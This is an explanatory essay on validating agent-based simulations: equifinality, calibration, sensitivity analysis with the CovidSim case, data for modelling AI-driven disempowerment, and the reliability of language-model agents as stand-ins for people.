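Windrum and colleagues describe two ways in which a good fit can mislead. One is over-parameterisation, where a model with realistic agents has so many adjustable parameters that it may be able to produce any result. Matching the data then doesn't show that the model is right, and modellers struggle to tell which assumption produced which result. Discarding the settings that conflict with the evidence helps, but it tends to leave several possible "worlds", as it did with the six firms.

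The other problem is that rival models can reproduce the same stylised facts. The best example from Windrum and colleagues is a 1982 model by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. It reproduces historical data on output, capital, labour and wages, but so do conventional growth models, which explain growth quite differently. Economists therefore couldn't use the data to choose between the two explanations. Windrum and colleagues suggest requiring a model to match many facts at once, and including only rules for individual behaviour that are supported by separate evidence.

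Ten years later, Fagiolo and colleagues found better tools but no complete solution. One of them, Francesco Lamperti, had tested how well different measures of distance could identify the process behind a set of data. He used four groups of 9 or 12 simple statistical processes and treated each process in turn as the real one. Comparing averages identified the right process in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the group, and comparing variances in only 17% to 33%. His own measure, which compares patterns of rises and falls over time, was right in 67% to 100%. So choosing good features of the data to compare helps a lot. But these processes were far simpler than an agent-based model, and the right answer was always among the candidates, which a modeller of a real society can't assume.

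Another approach compares causes as well as patterns. Two other members of the group estimated which economic variables affected which in US data from 1959 to 2014, then did the same for the output of a well-known agent-based model of the economy. The model matched 65% to 80% of the relationships. That result is hard to judge without knowing how rival models would score.

Choi and Choi object to the common practice of calling a model "validated" for reproducing patterns that its builders used to tune it, because this reasoning is circular.

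### One epidemic curve, two outcomes

Equifinality means that different parameter values or mechanisms fit the same data equally well. A simple epidemic model illustrates how much it can affect predictions. At the start, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infectious person infects b others per day, and a fraction g of infectious people recover each day. The number of infectious people therefore grows at a rate of b − g per day. The reproduction number R, the average number of people one case infects, is b/g. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

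Suppose that the number of infectious people is growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, which means that it doubles about every three and a half days. Two of the many settings that fit this are:

| | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission per day (b) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recovery per day (g) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Early growth per day (b − g) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
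| Reproduction number (b/g) | 3 | 2 |
| Share eventually infected if nothing changes | 94% | 80% |
| Reproduction number if contacts fall by 55% | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Result of that cut | The epidemic goes on | The epidemic dies out |

Even perfect counts of infectious people in the early weeks could not tell these two cases apart. Now suppose a government would accept the cost of a 55% cut in contacts only if it ended the epidemic. It should go ahead if recovery is fast and refuse if recovery is slow, so the same data support opposite decisions. (The cut would still do some good if recovery were slow. If people kept it up from the start, about 47% of them would eventually be infected instead of 94%.)

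The two curves eventually separate. Without any action, 30% of the population would be infectious at the peak if recovery were slow, and 15% if it were fast. But waiting for this difference to appear would rule out an early decision. It would be much better to follow a group of patients and record how long they stay infectious, since even a rough estimate would distinguish 5 days from 10.

Some decisions don't need this information. A cut of 70% would end the epidemic in both cases, and a cut of 40% would end it in neither. The outcome differs between the two cases only for cuts between 50% and 67%. In a note to their survey, Windrum and colleagues report a reviewer's suggestion that validation for a particular purpose succeeds if the data rule out enough models that all the remaining ones give the same answer to the policy question. By this standard, if these were the only two candidates,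 the early case counts would be good enough for deciding on a 70% cut but not on a 55% cut.

The same arithmetic applies to a corrupted instruction that spreads between AI agents while operators find and repair the affected ones. A security team can estimate only the difference between the rates of spread and repair from counts of affected agents. To know whether halving the messages between agents would stop the spread, the team also needs to know how long an agent typically stays corrupted.

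### Starting from micro-data

Modellers can measure how long patients stay infectious instead of inferring it from the epidemic curve. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona recommend the same approach, on a larger scale, for models of whole economies. They call an agent-based model "data-driven" if it takes at least one characteristic of every individual agent from data, or if its output follows at least one real series over time. Matching a long-run average does not count as following a series, because a model may produce recessions about as often as they occur without producing one in 2008. To get the timing right, a model also has to represent conditions that nobody observes directly, such as imbalances building up in the financial system.

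Fitting a model to data answers part of the complaint about over-parameterisation, because data can replace assumptions. One model simulates half a million people in the New York area during the first months of COVID-19. It uses mobility data instead of invented rules for commuting and school runs, and a single parameter represents how much people reduced their contacts out of fear. A model is also easier to refute if it has to reproduce a real time series. The model of the Washington DC housing market reproduced the market's course from 1997 to 2009 under the policies then in force. In simulations with different policies, stricter limits on the size of mortgages did far more to prevent the bubble than higher interest rates.

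Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona regard reproducing stylised facts as the minimum, and want modellers to drop any complicated assumption that doesn't improve the results. Some data-driven models have also forecast well on data that their builders had not used. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that a model which has reproduced real events gives more reliable answers about alternative policies than a purely abstract one. That is reasonable, but reproducing real events doesn't remove equifinality. Two models could both follow the housing boom closely and still predict different effects from a change in interest rates, just as the two epidemics matched until contacts fell.

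Fitting is also laborious, and preparing the starting data often takes more code than the model itself. For the New York model, the researchers used a survey of household spending that left out the rent homeowners in effect pay themselves, which official statistics count as consumption. They reconciled the two partly with ad hoc assumptions, so some of the arbitrary choices moved from the agents' rules to the preparation of the data. Tests on new data are still uncommon. Choi and Choi list six financial and economic models or families of models to illustrate the state of the evidence, and only one had been tested this way.

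A calibration procedure will usually return parameter values even if the model can't fit the data, however rich the data are. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, using a simulated second-hand luxury market divided into four parts by sales channel and buyers' residency. A large language model had written the simulated buyers' brand preferences in advance, and five parameters governed their choices. When they generated test data with the simulator itself, their method recovered the parameters in all four parts, though it was overconfident about one of them. But in all four parts, the real market lay outside the range of results that the simulator could plausibly produce.

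The most consistent error was in the price level of the brands people bought. The researchers added a parameter to correct it and allowed two others a wider range. These changes reduced the distance between the real and simulated markets from 1.6 to 1.8 times the acceptable limit to 1.1 to 1.5 times, which was still too far. Using statistics they had held back from both the fitting and the changes, they found another error, in how widely buyers differed in the number of brands they bought. They concluded that a model cannot reproduce this market if its buyers choose independently of one another and nothing in it explains those differences. They would have missed this useful finding if they had stopped at the best-fitting parameters.

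### What data exist for a society full of AI

Modellers of AI risk have three obvious kinds of data to match. Each can help to set some parameters but leaves others open.

| Data | What they can help to set | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI adoption | How quickly the share of firms or people using AI grows | How many give it up again, and how much authority users hand over |
| Records of AI incidents | What kinds of failure happen | How often they happen per agent or per task |
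| Logs of transactions between AI agents | Who deals with whom, and how agents respond to offers and prices | What agents do outside the platform that keeps the log |

Adoption surveys have the same weakness as the epidemic curve. Suppose the share of firms that let an AI system make hiring decisions rises from 20% to 25% in a year. The survey result would be the same whether 5% of all firms adopted the practice and none dropped it, or 15% adopted it and 10% dropped it. But in the second case, half of the firms that had been using AI went back to human decisions. This difference is crucial for gradual disempowerment, because the hypothesis is much more worrying if people rarely take back the decisions they have handed over. Surveying the same firms every year could distinguish the two cases.

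Incident records are harder to use. If the number of reports doubles, failures may have doubled, or people may be reporting twice as large a share of them. Even if failures have doubled, there may be twice as many agents, each as reliable as before. Windrum and colleagues point out that every dataset reflects somebody's choices about what to record and keep. Incident records are an extreme case, since a company may have good reasons not to publicise its failures.

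Transaction logs come closest to the micro-data that have improved economic models. They could supply the links between agents and evidence about the rules agents follow, but the companies that hold the logs may be unwilling or unable to share them. Shao and colleagues worked with confidential sales records and instead released aggregate statistics, artificial test data and their code. AI companies could do the same, so that outsiders could check the method, though not the original data.

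No data exist for some of the most important quantities, such as how dependent on AI a government would have to become before it could no longer reverse course, or how much influence voters would keep if the state no longer needed their work or their taxes. When data are missing for one country, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona suggest borrowing them from a similar one, and in their experience this barely affects the overall results. But no existing country is similar enough to a society run largely by AI. States that live on oil revenue might offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on taxpayers, but people still run those states.

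Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta describe a more cautious procedure proposed by the economists Claudia Werker and Thomas Brenner. If there are no reliable data on a parameter, the modeller gives it a wide range, discards the settings that conflict with whatever evidence exists, and looks for features that all the remaining settings share. Those features should also hold in the real system if the model contains no crucial false assumption. In a simulation of gradual disempowerment, the remaining settings would probably include some in which people keep their influence and others in which they lose it. The modeller could then report which parameters separate the two groups and are therefore most worth measuring.

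## Testing how far the results depend on the assumptions

Modellers use sensitivity analysis to find out which parameters are most worth measuring. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's predictions vary when its uncertain inputs vary, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each input. Many people confuse the two, and economists often say "sensitivity analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis.

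### Varying one input, or all of them

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one output, such as the number of firms that eventually switch to AI.
2. Give each uncertain input a range, and decide how likely the values within it are.
3. Draw many combinations of values and run the model with each.
4. Measure how much the output varies. This is the uncertainty analysis.
5. Work out how much of the variation comes from each input.

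A very common alternative that takes less computing is to change one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to its usual value, moves one to its minimum and maximum, puts it back and goes on to the next. The results are easy to interpret, because only one input can have caused each change. This works well if the model is linear, so that an input has the same effect whatever values the others have. In other models it can miss almost all of the inputs' effects, because it never changes two inputs together.

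Suppose that Y = X₁ × X₂, and that each input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. If X₂ is held at 0, the centre of its range, Y stays at 0 whatever the value of X₁. The same is true of X₂ when X₁ is held at 0. Varying one input at a time from the centre therefore makes both seem irrelevant, even though together they determine Y completely.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this mistake by varying all the inputs together. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

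Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, the modeller holds Xᵢ at one value, averages Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ. The index compares the variance of those averages with the total variance of Y. As *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains, it gives the reduction in variance to expect from fixing Xᵢ. The total index also counts interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. *SSRCA* (2025), which applies it to agent-based models, defines it as

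Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The modeller holds every input except Xᵢ fixed, measures how much Y still varies, and averages that variation over the possible values of the other inputs.

In the example, Y has a variance of 1/9. The average of Y is 0 whatever value X₁ is fixed at, so the first-order index of X₁ is 0. If X₂ is fixed instead, the variance of Y is X₂²/3, which averages 1/9, so the total index of X₁ is 1. X₂ has the same indices. All the variation comes from the interaction, and a modeller who calculated only first-order indices would miss it too.

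The six firms give a less extreme case. With three quarters of the records, E's and F's thresholds could each be 4, 5 or 6, and D's could be 2 or 3. Whether D's is 2 or 3 makes no difference, so the table shows how many firms eventually switch for each combination of E's and F's thresholds.

| | F's threshold is 4 | F's threshold is 5 | F's threshold is 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E's threshold is 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
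| E's threshold is 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |
| E's threshold is 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |

The nine totals have a variance of 0.77 and the three averages a variance of 0.32, so E's first-order index is 42%. F's is also 42%, and the remaining 16% comes from their interaction. For example, lowering E's threshold from 5 to 4 adds two firms if F's is 5, but only one if F's is 6. E's total index is 42% plus 16%, or 58%.

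D's index is zero only because the records rule out a threshold of 4, which would have stopped the process at three firms. A sensitivity index depends on the ranges the modeller chose, so an important input can have a low index if its range is too narrow.

### Why modellers still change one input at a time

When a model has ten inputs, changing one at a time tests very little of the possible combinations. Saltelli and colleagues picture those combinations as a ten-dimensional cube. All the tested points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills only 0.25% of it. In their review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, 34% analysed sensitivity by changing one input at a time, and 41% varied inputs together. The rest did no sensitivity analysis or didn't make their method clear. Fewer than one in ten of the models were definitely linear.

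A common way to estimate Sobol indices takes N × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of inputs and N is often in the hundreds or thousands. Ten inputs and an N of 1,000 would require 12,000 runs. According to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), long run times can make a meaningful analysis of this kind unfeasible. Modellers can reduce the number of runs by first using Morris screening, which changes one input at a time from many starting points. If Y = X₁ × X₂, changing either input alone has no effect when both start at zero, but almost any other starting point reveals an effect, so Morris screening would quickly find that both inputs matter. Modellers can then calculate Sobol indices for only the inputs that seem important.

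Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that modellers may be tempted to narrow the ranges of their inputs, because varying every input honestly may produce such a wide range of outcomes that the model looks useless. Anyone who receives a suspiciously precise result should therefore ask where the input ranges came from.

### What happened when researchers varied CovidSim's inputs

CovidSim, an agent-based model from Imperial College London, simulates people mixing in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. Imperial published its results in March 2020 as "Report 9", and they helped to move the UK government from a strategy of herd immunity towards suppressing COVID-19. The Royal Society later commissioned independent researchers to test the model. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

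The input files contained 940 parameters. Many of them, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulating COVID-19 at the time. The researchers took advice from Imperial's modellers and picked 60 parameters covering interventions, the disease and geography. They gave each a range drawn from data or expert opinion and treated all values within it as equally likely. An adaptive algorithm started with a single value for every parameter and tried more values only for those that turned out to affect the results. This left 19 parameters for the final test, which took 3,000 runs on a supercomputer for each of two scenarios.

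Both scenarios combined isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures started when weekly new intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when they fell below another.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start and stop the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
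| Initial reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Output spread divided by input spread | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance due to the three most important parameters | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 parameters, without interactions | just under 80% | about 90% |

The output's relative spread (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was up to about three times that of the inputs. This doesn't show that the model was unstable, because simply multiplying eight independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195, would also give an output with about three times their relative spread.

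The three most important parameters were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the amount of contact that remained under social distancing, and the delay before people with suspected infections isolated. The first dominated only early in the epidemic. The other two describe how people respond to the rules. The model's geography had comparatively little effect, so the government could have learned more from measuring behaviour than from refining the geography.

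In the stricter scenario, CovidSim predicted 9,500 deaths over 800 days with its default values. The average over the researchers' runs was almost twice as high, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times the 8,700 deaths in Report 9. Part of this difference may come from the choice of ranges. For instance, the default delay before isolation was one day, but the researchers varied it from half a day to three and a half days.

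Even this wide distribution did not match the actual deaths in the UK. They were clearly higher than predicted in the stricter scenario, and the predictions in the looser scenario were closer but still poor. In both scenarios, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Estimating the intensive-care levels from hospital data instead barely improved the results. The researchers concluded that measuring the uncertainty in parameters is not enough, because the model's structure and the chosen scenario also matter.

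Peter Coveney, who led the team, told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that Imperial's modellers had done the best job possible under the circumstances, and the team did not conclude that governments should abandon the model. Coveney wants modellers to run a model many times and report a range of outcomes with probabilities, as weather forecasters do. A good reason for this, given by Edeling and Crommelin, is that a single prediction of how many patients will need intensive care may be safely below the number of beds even though the model gives a substantial probability of exceeding it.

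Reporting probabilities is better than reporting one number, but probabilities that reflect only uncertainty in the parameters can be badly overconfident, as they would have been in this case.

### Doubt about the structure and the scenario

Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's actors, rules and links. For example, CovidSim did not explicitly represent infections within hospitals and care homes, although these made up a significant part of the spread in the UK. It also left out face masks and contact tracing. Varying the existing parameters could not show how much these omissions mattered.

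Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about the conditions in which the model runs, such as the policies in force, the date the epidemic starts and the initial reproduction number. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that CovidSim could track British deaths well if the initial reproduction number was between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than the values in Report 9. This suggests that much of the bias came from the scenario. But they acknowledged that changing other scenario parameters could also make the model fit the data, so the good fit does not show which assumption was wrong.

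Rice and colleagues' simulation of school closures shows that a result can hold when a parameter is varied but still depend on something the model leaves out. In the simulation, closing schools and universities on top of isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 increased total deaths, because it postponed infections to a later wave that reached more old people. Children kept at home might infect their families, so Rice and colleagues also tried an extremely high infection rate at home. This made little difference compared with the effect of the closures. However, the simulation had no vaccine. If a vaccine arrived before the later wave, it might prevent many of the postponed infections, and closing schools could save lives.

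Running several independent models can expose structural uncertainty. Separate teams answer the same question for the same scenario, but each chooses its own actors and rules. If the answers differ, the structural uncertainty is at least as large as the gap between them. Agreement is more reassuring if the models have little in common. Imperial used this argument to defend its advice. In Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020), *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*, a spokesman said that several groups with different models had all concluded that the pandemic would overwhelm the health service without extreme social distancing.

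Models can also agree because they share an assumption. In the same newspaper, the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta wrote that two extreme scenarios fitted the data. In one, the virus killed about 1% of those infected and had reached less than 10% of the population by the time of the lockdown. In the other, it killed as few as 0.01% and had reached more than half. Models that all assumed a 1% fatality rate could have agreed with one another without ruling out the second scenario. Gupta proposed testing people for antibodies, which was the right way to find out. Rice and colleagues report that about 5% of people tested positive by June 2020, which may have been an underestimate but was far below the level in the second scenario.

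### The dispute over CovidSim's code

Much of the public criticism of CovidSim was about the quality of its code. Imperial did not release the code behind Report 9, but published a cleaned-up version in April 2020. In *Communications of the ACM*, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge listed the main complaints, including a lack of explanatory comments, poor organisation and assumptions buried in the code. A software executive called it a "buggy mess" in the *Sunday Telegraph*.

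The most serious complaint was that identical inputs could give different results. A simulation can use random numbers, but a run should be repeatable if it starts from the same "seed", the number that determines the random sequence. Researchers at Edinburgh found that two otherwise identical runs gave quite different results if the second reused a network file that the first had created. A developer provided a fix.

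Others then tried to reproduce Report 9. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge ran the released code and found that most figures differed from the original by less than 5%, the university reported. Rice and colleagues also reproduced the main results. They attributed the small differences to averaging over ten runs, a new population dataset and a different method of assigning people to schools and workplaces. Edeling and colleagues had access to the original code and reproduced its results exactly, but only on one cloud computing service. Their attempts on a Linux machine failed.

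These checks answered the claim that nobody could reproduce the results, but they did not show whether the results were right. Nüst and Eglen (2021) say in *CODECHECK* that such a check confirms that code generates the reported output, but not that it implements the right algorithm for the problem. Wooldridge concluded that the code was not pretty, but that later analysis had not found it fundamentally flawed.

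The critics also focused on one of the smaller sources of error. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths varied by only about 5% between runs with different random numbers. Changing the parameters could multiply the deaths in the stricter scenario by five or six, and moving from that scenario to the looser one raised the default prediction from 9,500 to at least 50,000. But chance matters much more for some other questions. The date of the national peak varied by about five days between runs, while the date of an outbreak in a particular town varied by months.

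Wooldridge's point about buried assumptions matters more than the complaints about style, because outsiders can't easily vary an assumption they can't find. Good sensitivity analysis also helps find bugs. Saltelli and colleagues say that modellers almost always discover errors in the code when they vary all the inputs together.

### What to vary first in a model of AI risk

An analyst of AI risk should first test the structural choices that could reverse the conclusion and have little evidence behind them. One such choice is whether people in the model can take back decisions they have handed to AI. Suppose each year a fraction a of the firms without AI hiring systems adopt one, and a fraction r of the firms with one go back to human decisions. The share of firms using AI eventually settles at a/(a + r).

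A rise in this share from 20% to 25% in a year is consistent with very different values of a and r. If no firm dropped AI, r is 0 and every firm eventually uses it. If half of the firms using AI went back to human decisions, r is 50%, a is 18.75% and the share settles at only 27%.

Two other assumptions to vary early are whether AI agents fail independently or together, and whether an agent responds to the share of its neighbours that have switched or to a single one. In Watts's cascade model, extra links can prevent a large cascade if agents respond to the share, but only help it if they respond to a single neighbour. A regulator deciding whether to limit connections between agents would therefore get opposite advice from the two versions.

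Standard methods of sensitivity analysis don't easily handle choices between decision rules. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026), a study of farming decisions, notes that most methods assume every combination of inputs is possible, whereas some inputs exist only under particular rules. For instance, a model in which firms copy their most profitable competitor may have no threshold to vary. The simplest solution is to analyse each set of rules separately and compare the conclusions. Within each version, the analyst can vary the numbers, starting with those that have the widest plausible ranges, and repeat runs with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance. If language models play the actors, the analyst should also vary the wording of their prompts.

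A conclusion may hold for every parameter value tested only because an assumption guarantees it. Suppose the analyst of AI hiring fixes r at 0, so that no firm ever stops using AI, and varies a from 1% to 50%. Every run ends with all firms using AI, and changing a affects only how quickly that happens. The result looks robust, but it follows from fixing r at 0.

As with the bonus for cooperating agents, the way to check is to relax the rule that most directly produces the conclusion and run the model again. A model may still be useful if its conclusion disappears. Segregation on Schelling's grid would disappear if the residents had no preferences about their neighbours, but few people would have foreseen the segregation from those preferences. Anyone could predict the hiring model's outcome from its rules, so an analyst would do better to find out how often firms go back to human decisions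 than to run the simulation.

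## Using language models as the simulated agents

Modellers can use a large language model instead of inventing rules for their actors. They write a description of a person or firm and the situation it faces, then ask the language model what that actor would do next.

### How a language-model agent is built

Suppose that firm D in the six-firm example becomes a language-model agent. It needs:

- a persona, which is a short description such as "a regional insurer with 40 customer-service staff and a cautious board"
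- a memory, which records what the firm has seen and done, such as which competitors have switched
- a prompt, which is the text that the program sends to the language model each quarter, combining the persona, the relevant memories and the current situation with a request for a decision
- an action, which the program reads from the reply, here "switch" or "wait"

The program then updates the simulated market, adds the new events to the firms' memories and starts the next quarter. It no longer includes the threshold of 3, though Firm D might still wait until three competitors have switched.

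*Generative Agents* (2023) made this design popular with its village of 25 agents, which the Explore Policy team cites. The agents also drew general conclusions from their memories and planned their days. In the paper's test, 100 people compared the agents' interview answers with answers from other versions of the agents and answers a human had written for the same character.

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of writing about how people behave, so the agents can respond to situations that the modeller never anticipated. They might even help with the Lucas critique. If a new law limits firm D's liability, the modeller can include the law in the prompt, and the agent's decision may change. But the agent's decisions still depend on a rule, which is now inside a neural network that even its developers can't fully explain. The modeller's wording of the persona and prompt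 also affects those decisions.

### How well the agents imitate people

Supporters hope to try out policies on simulated people before real ones. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses agents based on survey data to judge Canada's national AI strategy, and lists earlier simulations of a universal basic income and of efforts to reduce vaccine hesitancy.

The best evidence for this approach comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised paper) information about one participant at a time, leaving out the answers it had to predict, and had it answer as that person. The table shows how often different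 methods matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

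People don't always give the same answers when asked again, so researchers often divide an agent's score by the participants' own consistency. The best agents score 92% on this measure, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75%. The best agents therefore covered two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is a fairer summary than the 92% alone. This is still impressive, and agents given only demographic facts covered almost none of the gap.

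The agents did much worse at predicting behaviour. In economic games with real money, even those with the most information did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, and they acted more like ideal profit-maximisers than the participants did. In five experiments, the best agents ranked the effects well by size but typically exaggerated them about fivefold. If that pattern held more widely, a simulation might rank two policies correctly and be useless for deciding whether either is worth its cost.

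In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, with people who had already answered more than 500 questions. A language model received each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions in their place. Its accuracy, measured by how close its answers were to the person's on the response scale, averaged 74.8%. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between real and simulated answers to a given question averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.15 achieved with demographic facts alone. The simulated averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking only about ten real people.

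The gap between the two results may partly reflect Park and colleagues' newer language model and their use of a famous survey. Park and colleagues did confirm one of Peng and colleagues' complaints, finding that agents given only demographic facts agreed more often with an agent that knew nothing about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). For agents given interviews and surveys, the order reversed, to 64% and 73%. Rich information can therefore produce agents that resemble particular people, at least in their opinions on familiar topics, but it doesn't always do so. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test on personality questionnaires, found that many models achieved a low average error by staying close to what is typical of the population.

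Simple baselines are also hard to beat. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026), whose company sells such simulations, trained a model on published survey results from about 40 countries. He tested it on surveys conducted after the release of the language model he started from, and compared it with a simple rule that assumes each group will differ from the national result by as much as it did last time. The rule misplaced 4.1% of answers and his model misplaced 4.6%. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did slightly better than the rule, at 3.7% to 3.9%, but their training data may have included some of these surveys.

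Imam also simulated how passengers would respond to the planned closure of a metro section. A conventional estimate was that 9.3% would change their behaviour. His model predicted 45%, and the length of the delay barely affected its answers, which is hard to believe. When he gave it the conventional estimate as a starting point, it predicted 11.8%. He has recorded that prediction in advance to compare it with what passengers do, which is the right kind of out-of-sample test.

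### Too little variety

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In Park and colleagues' study, the answers of agents given only demographic facts varied 70% as much as real people's, and the answers of the best-informed agents varied 87% as much.

A small loss of variety can change an outcome completely. The six firms' thresholds average 2.5. If a simulation got that average right but moved every threshold 30% closer to the average, Firm A's threshold would rise from 0 to 0.75, and A would wait for another firm to go first. So would all the others, and the total would fall from five switches to none. Even a 13% shift would have this effect. Spread in survey answers is not the same as spread in thresholds, but anyone who uses language-model agents to study cascades should check that the most unusual actors differ enough from the average.

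### How researchers have validated these simulations

Few simulations of whole groups have faced tests as strict as these. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact in order to reproduce human social behaviour. In 22 of them, the main form of validation was subjective. Typically, somebody judged whether the agents' behaviour was believable, or the researchers argued that it resembled a well-known social pattern. Fifteen studies used no other form of validation. In some studies, a language model did the judging. Most of the 35 relied on a single run, although a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. One person classified all the studies, so the counts could be slightly off, but validation was clearly weak overall.

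Believability is weak evidence because an agent can sound convincing and still make unrealistic decisions. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that developers of role-playing agents mainly aim for coherent speech that stays in character, whereas a simulation needs agents whose decisions respond realistically to incentives and constraints. Larooij and Törnberg similarly argue that if a simulation is meant to show how a social media algorithm affects users, researchers should check how the agents share posts, not whether their posts read like human ones. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence. In one, the agents showed more herd behaviour than people do.

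Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make agent-based models harder to validate. Nobody can trace why a prompt produced a particular decision, and language models often exaggerate stereotypes about the groups they portray. They may also reproduce known results from their training data. In one study that Larooij and Törnberg review, agents stayed at home during a simulated epidemic, much as people did during COVID-19. The language model could have been reasoning realistically or repeating what its training texts describe.

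A language model may have learned the modeller's test data in training, so setting data aside is no longer enough to make a test out-of-sample. For example, the 2008 financial crisis is not a fair test of language-model agents, because their training data contain so many descriptions of it. The training data also contain many stories and forecasts in which AI takes over, so if a simulated society loses control to AI, that outcome may partly reflect those stories and forecasts.

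Language models used as agents may have memorised the cases that could be used to test them. Simulating something new would avoid this, but Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training data. A society run largely by AI is such a situation, so the agents may be least reliable in the cases that matter to modellers of AI risk.

Schelling's grid avoided these difficulties because it was so simple that anyone could see why segregation appeared. Simulations with language-model agents lack that clarity, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that they do not yet have the empirical support to make up for it. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using such simulations mainly to explore ideas at an early stage.

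### The same persona in a different layout

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how far results depend on details that most modellers would consider trivial. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same scores as in the earlier example of cooperation. The persona always described a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term score and looks for weaknesses in its opponent. Only the format changed between versions, from plain sentences to a bulleted list or a table. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

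GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was written as a list than when it was written in sentences. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. In an October 2026 follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with sentences and 23% with a list. A researcher could have concluded that these agents nearly always cooperate or that they rarely do, depending on the persona's format.

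The wording of the personas differed slightly. The sentence version begins by telling the agent what it is, while the list version contains only commands, and this may explain part of the gap. But few modellers would have expected such a difference to matter.

The follow-up also measured the effect of format when an agent plays against simple fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates. The table gives the size of the change in cooperation in percentage points, averaged over four opponents in the case of the fixed programs.

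| Language model | Sentences to list, against fixed programs | Sentences to list, against another agent | Sentences to table, against fixed programs | Sentences to table, against another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

In tests of GPT-5.2 against fixed programs, the table format had the largest effect. Between two agents, the list had a huge effect and the table had almost none. So testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal which details will matter once they interact.

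Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19 points in the follow-up, and changing the format of their memory moved it by at most 6 points.

Ye and colleagues' other experiment simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation responded to their neighbours' posts for 15 rounds. In the May paper, slightly raising the chance that like-minded agents were linked at the start increased the share of interactions within opinion groups from 46% to 54%. The strength of the echo chamber depended on which group held the best-connected positions, but whether one formed did not. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber a little. Neither the length of the agents' memory nor how often they were active had a significant effect.

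An October paper reversed two of these results for GPT-5.2. It found that how often agents were active mattered and that the number of posts did not. Both papers used 30 runs per condition, so even a careful study's list of harmless details may not be replicated.

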